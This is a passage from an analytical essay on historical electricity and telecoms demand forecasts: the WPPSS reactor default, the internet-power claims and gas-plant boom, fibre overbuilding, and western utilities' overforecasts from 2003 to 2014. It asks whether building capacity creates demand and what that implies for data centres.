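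Seattle had the same offer, but its city council voted against joining in July 1976, the month the other utilities signed. To settle a lawsuit by environmentalists, the city had commissioned its own forecast, which predicted that people would use less electricity as its price rose and that conservation could replace new plants. The comparison offers rare evidence of how a different forecast affects investment, though Seattle also had stronger opposition to nuclear power than many of the towns that signed.

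The forecast was far too high. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) reports that utilities had expected regional consumption to grow by 7% a year from 1970 to 1980, which would nearly have doubled it. It grew by about 4% a year, or 48% over the decade. According to *Financial History*, the region used 15,105 MW in 1981–82, and the committee's first estimate had been more than 4,000 MW higher, a difference greater than the full output of three of the reactors.

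The expected cost of the five reactors rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Bonneville had agreed to cover the first three, so it raised its rates by 107% in December 1979, 61% in July 1981, 54% in October 1982 and 22% in November 1983. Together, these increases multiplied its rates by

2.07 × 1.61 × 1.54 × 1.22 = 6.3.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco blamed the slowdown in demand on the higher prices that the reactors caused. If so, the forecast helped prevent the demand it predicted. But Bonneville's steep price increases only began at the end of 1979, so they can't explain most of the shortfall in the 1970s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the break in the trend to the mid-1970s energy shocks. Bonneville's increases better explain why electricity use in the region then began to fall.

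The agency cancelled the fourth and fifth reactors in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal power to sign the take-or-pay contracts, and that summer the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The federal securities regulator called it the largest default of publicly issued securities in US history (SEC 1988). Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

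Courts upheld the separate contracts for the first three reactors, so Bonneville's customers had to pay for all three. The agency finished only one of them, in 1984. The customers owed $87 million for the two unfinished reactors in 2020 alone, and the last payment is due in 2028. Who bore the loss depended on the legal details of each contract, which is a reason to be careful about treating a signed contract as proof that somebody will pay.

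The region had to pay for the four unfinished reactors, but they never supplied any power, so they could not have attracted customers who might have helped the high forecast come true.

### The internet and the gas-plant boom

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) contains the article and the argument that followed. Mills was an adviser to the Greening Earth Society, a group linked to the coal industry.

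Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the claim against measurements. Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories draw 1,000 watts, but the researchers found that a computer and monitor draw 150 to 200. At the 12 hours a week that Forbes gave as the average time online, 1,000 watts comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year and 150 watts comes to 94. Koomey (2000) reports in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* that such corrections cut the estimate of the internet's share of electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1%. All office, telecoms and network equipment used about 3%, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

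National electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, but by only 2.1% a year after that, as the internet spread. Even in 2025, data centres used 4.8% of US electricity, about a tenth of the share Mills and Huber had projected for all digital equipment by 2009.

Power companies were then starting to build gas plants on a huge scale, and they added well over 100 GW between 2000 and 2004. Lovins has blamed the internet forecast for some of the losses that followed. In 1999, Mills told Lovins that he was discussing what the research meant for "Enron and other companies" with Rob Bradley, who worked at the energy trader Enron. This is some evidence that the industry was interested, but it does not show that anybody ordered a turbine because of the forecast.

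Investors also had better reasons than the internet forecast to build power plants. By October 2000, according to Hirsh, 23 states had passed laws letting customers choose their power supplier, which opened the market to independent generators. Gas had also been cheap. Then California ran short of power, and the average wholesale price there rose from about $20 per megawatt-hour in 1998 to more than $300 in February 2001. Companies would have wanted to build at that price even without the forecast. The forecast probably made the boom easier to finance, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

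By early 2002 the California price had fallen back to between $30 and $35. Mirant and Calpine, two of the largest independent generators, later went bankrupt. Their shareholders and lenders lost heavily because the companies, unlike regulated utilities, could not add the cost of idle plants to household bills. Many of the plants became busy years later, when shale drilling made gas cheap enough to replace coal. They took over generation from older plants, while total demand for electricity hardly grew.

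### The fibre-optic boom

Telecoms companies made a similar bet on internet traffic. In the late 1990s, many believed it was doubling every three or four months, and the Forbes article repeated the three-month figure. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and 4,096-fold in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year, or growing about eightfold in three years.

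Companies laid far more long-distance cable than anyone could use. Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and their investors bore most of the loss. But traffic kept growing, and the surplus cable made it cheap to send data over long distances. Online video, which became popular in the middle of the decade, would have been more expensive to offer without that surplus.

This is the best modern example of spare capacity drawing in new uses, but it's hard to say how large the effect was. Households also needed faster connections, which the long-distance cables did not provide. Engineers were also finding ways to send more data through each fibre, so prices would have fallen even if companies had laid less of it. Once cable is in the ground, sending more data costs almost nothing, whereas a gas plant burns fuel for every kilowatt-hour, so a surplus of power plants can't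 cut the price of electricity nearly as far as a surplus of cable can cut the price of sending data.

### Twelve western utilities, 2003 to 2014

Famous disasters may give a distorted picture, because people seldom write histories of ordinary plans. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by studying 12 of the largest utilities in the western US, excluding California's three big investor-owned companies. It compares the forecasts in resource plans these utilities filed between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand up to 2014.

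All but one of the utilities overestimated how fast energy use would grow, and eight of the 11 that forecast peak demand overestimated that too. The table gives the four utilities that expected the fastest growth in energy use and the three that expected the slowest.

| Utility | Forecast growth in energy use (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6 | 0.2 |
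| Nevada Power | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Seattle City Light | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| NorthWestern Energy | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Carvallo and colleagues report that the utilities with the highest forecasts generally had the slowest growth. Across all 12 utilities, the correlation between forecast and actual growth in energy use is weak, about −0.3, and could easily be due to chance in so small a group. But if high forecasts had done much to raise demand, the correlation should have been positive.

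The recession that began in 2008 was the main reason for the errors, and utilities were slow to accept how long its effects would last. Avista, a utility in Washington State, predicted in 2009 that the recession would end by 2011, and still assumed this in its 2011 plan. Most of the 12 utilities came to buy their economic forecasts from the same firm, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. One planner told the researchers that an unnamed outside forecasting firm had consistently overstated the recovery in the planner's area. The planner thought utilities may have used the firm partly because regulators trusted outside forecasts more than the utilities' own.

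The utilities nevertheless bought almost as much capacity as they had planned. The figures below count only the capacity the researchers expected to be available at the peak.

| | Capacity or demand (GW) |
|---|---|
| Forecast growth in peak demand to 2014 | About 9 |
| Capacity the utilities planned to add | About 12 |
| Capacity they added | About 11 |
| Capacity added from 2007 to 2014 | More than 8 |
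| Actual growth in peak demand from 2007 to 2014 | Less than 1 |

Carvallo and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts may matter less for utilities' purchases than people believe, because the purchases did not follow changes in load. The totals suggest that forecasts still had a substantial effect on investment, since utilities kept to plans based on high forecasts even after the demand failed to appear. Many had calculated in those plans that slower growth would let them buy less or later, but there is little sign that they did.

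The utilities added 11 GW, or about 1.2 GW for each gigawatt of forecast growth, which is close to what a utility needs once it allows for reserves. This ratio overstates the forecasts' effect on investment, because about 2.5 GW of old plants closed and some of the new capacity replaced them. Subtracting that 2.5 GW lowers the ratio to a little over 0.9. State rules on renewable energy may also have required some of the purchases regardless of the forecast. The totals also depend on the researchers' estimates of how much each kind of plant contributes at peak demand, which they checked partly by comparing the planned capacity with the forecasts.

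The link looks weaker for individual utilities. A follow-up study of the same 12 utilities, *Exploring the relationship between planning and procurement in Western U.S. electric utilities*, found that planned and purchased capacity matched in total, but that utilities often bought different kinds of plant than they had planned. They relied heavily on the latest information when buying and used little of the long-term analysis. A forecast may therefore determine roughly how much utilities build, but not which plants.

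New capacity did very little to raise demand. Even if it had caused all the growth in peak demand after 2007, each gigawatt of new capacity would have added only about 0.1 GW of demand. The recession may have hidden a larger effect, since demand could have fallen further without the new plants, but nobody has found evidence of that.

Other utilities made similar errors in the 2010s. According to Utility Dive, RMI concluded that load forecasts had typically been too high by one percentage point for each year ahead, so a ten-year forecast would be about 10% too high. Mark Dyson of RMI estimated the resulting surplus at 40 GW beyond normal reserves.

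This period may still be a poor guide to the 2020s. The western utilities were mostly forecasting ordinary growth in population and business, and the economy then grew less than they expected. Today's utilities have requests for more power than they can deliver, and some recent forecasts of data-centre capacity have been too low and others too high. But the finding that utilities with more industrial customers tended to make larger errors still applies. This happened partly because factories announce when they plan to open or expand but rarely warn that they will close. Data centres are much larger than most factories, so a utility that depends on a few of them could make even larger errors.

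### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have also underestimated demand. By the mid-1980s, utilities had cut their forecasts so far that demand began to exceed them. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand* reports that utilities attributed a surge in demand in 1983 to the weather, then failed to foresee strong demand in 1984. The article suggests they had overlooked the effect of falling real prices. A later article in Public Utilities Fortnightly, *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball*, compared NERC's forecasts since 1983 with what had happened and found that every one it could check had underestimated growth in US peak demand.

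A reader objected in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* that forecasts assume average weather on the day of the peak, while the actual peak depends on the real weather. This is a fair criticism of any single comparison between a forecast and the actual peak. It explains a series of errors in the same direction less convincingly, unless those summers were consistently hotter than forecasters had assumed.

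The low forecasts of the 1980s were not self-fulfilling, because utilities still had surplus capacity from their earlier, high forecasts. With demand growing 2.5% a year and no new plants, the reserve margin would have taken about 11 years to fall from its 1982 level of 57% to 20%. Customers eventually used much of the excess capacity, but about a decade later than forecast, and most of them would presumably have come even if it had not been built.

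The Northwest ran short of electricity in 2000–01. In the 1990s its utilities had bought cheap power on the market instead of securing their own supplies. Then a drought cut hydroelectric output while California was also short of power. West Coast prices averaged more than $700 per megawatt-hour over one month, compared with about $30 in earlier years, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council (2020). California's grid operator declared 38 top-level emergencies in the first half of 2001, and the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, went bankrupt. Hirsh also blames expensive gas, badly designed market rules and companies that kept plants out of the market to raise prices, so the crisis was only partly due to underestimating demand.

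California's electricity crisis showed that a shortage can hold load down. Californians cut their peak demand by almost 9% in 2001 and their total use by almost 7%, helped by rebates for efficient appliances. The lower load could be mistaken for evidence that the state had needed less power than people feared.

The shortage also led California to commit to buying too much power. The state signed about $43 billion of long-term contracts at around $70 per megawatt-hour, and within a year the market price had fallen to half that. Customers who had already paid for the shortage then had to pay for these contracts too.

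### When did building create demand?

| Forecast | What companies built | What demand did | Who paid for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity use grows by about 7% a year (1950s to 1973) | Ever larger plants, ordered ahead of demand | Grew as forecast until 1973, then by about 2% a year | Mostly utility customers, after 1973 |
| Northwest use grows by 7% a year (around 1970) | One reactor of the five they started | Grew by about 4% a year in the 1970s | Bondholders and Bonneville's customers |
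| Digital equipment uses half of US electricity by about 2009 | Gas plants, mainly for other reasons | About 3% in 2000 | Investors in independent generators |
| Internet traffic doubles every three or four months (late 1990s) | Far too much long-distance fibre | Doubled about once a year | Telecoms investors |
| Peak demand at western utilities rises by about 9 GW (2003 to 2014) | About 11 GW | Rose by less than 1 GW after 2007 | Mostly utility customers |

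Forecasts led directly to construction in Washington and at the western utilities, and belief in fast-growing traffic led companies to build fibre networks. Only the postwar utilities and the fibre companies seem to have created much demand by building, and in both cases the new capacity made the service far cheaper. The postwar forecasts came true for as long as new capacity kept making electricity cheaper. The fibre companies' forecasts were so high that the companies failed even though capacity became very cheap. In the Northwest, construction raised electricity prices and probably reduced demand.

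New power plants can't make AI much cheaper, since electricity is a small part of its cost. In that respect, data centres are more like the western utilities' customers than the users of cheap fibre. But many data-centre developers are waiting for power, while the western utilities had no such queue after 2008, nor did the Northwest when its demand fell in the early 1980s. These cases are therefore good evidence of what happens when utilities build for demand that never appears, but much weaker evidence of how many more data centres would open if power were available sooner.
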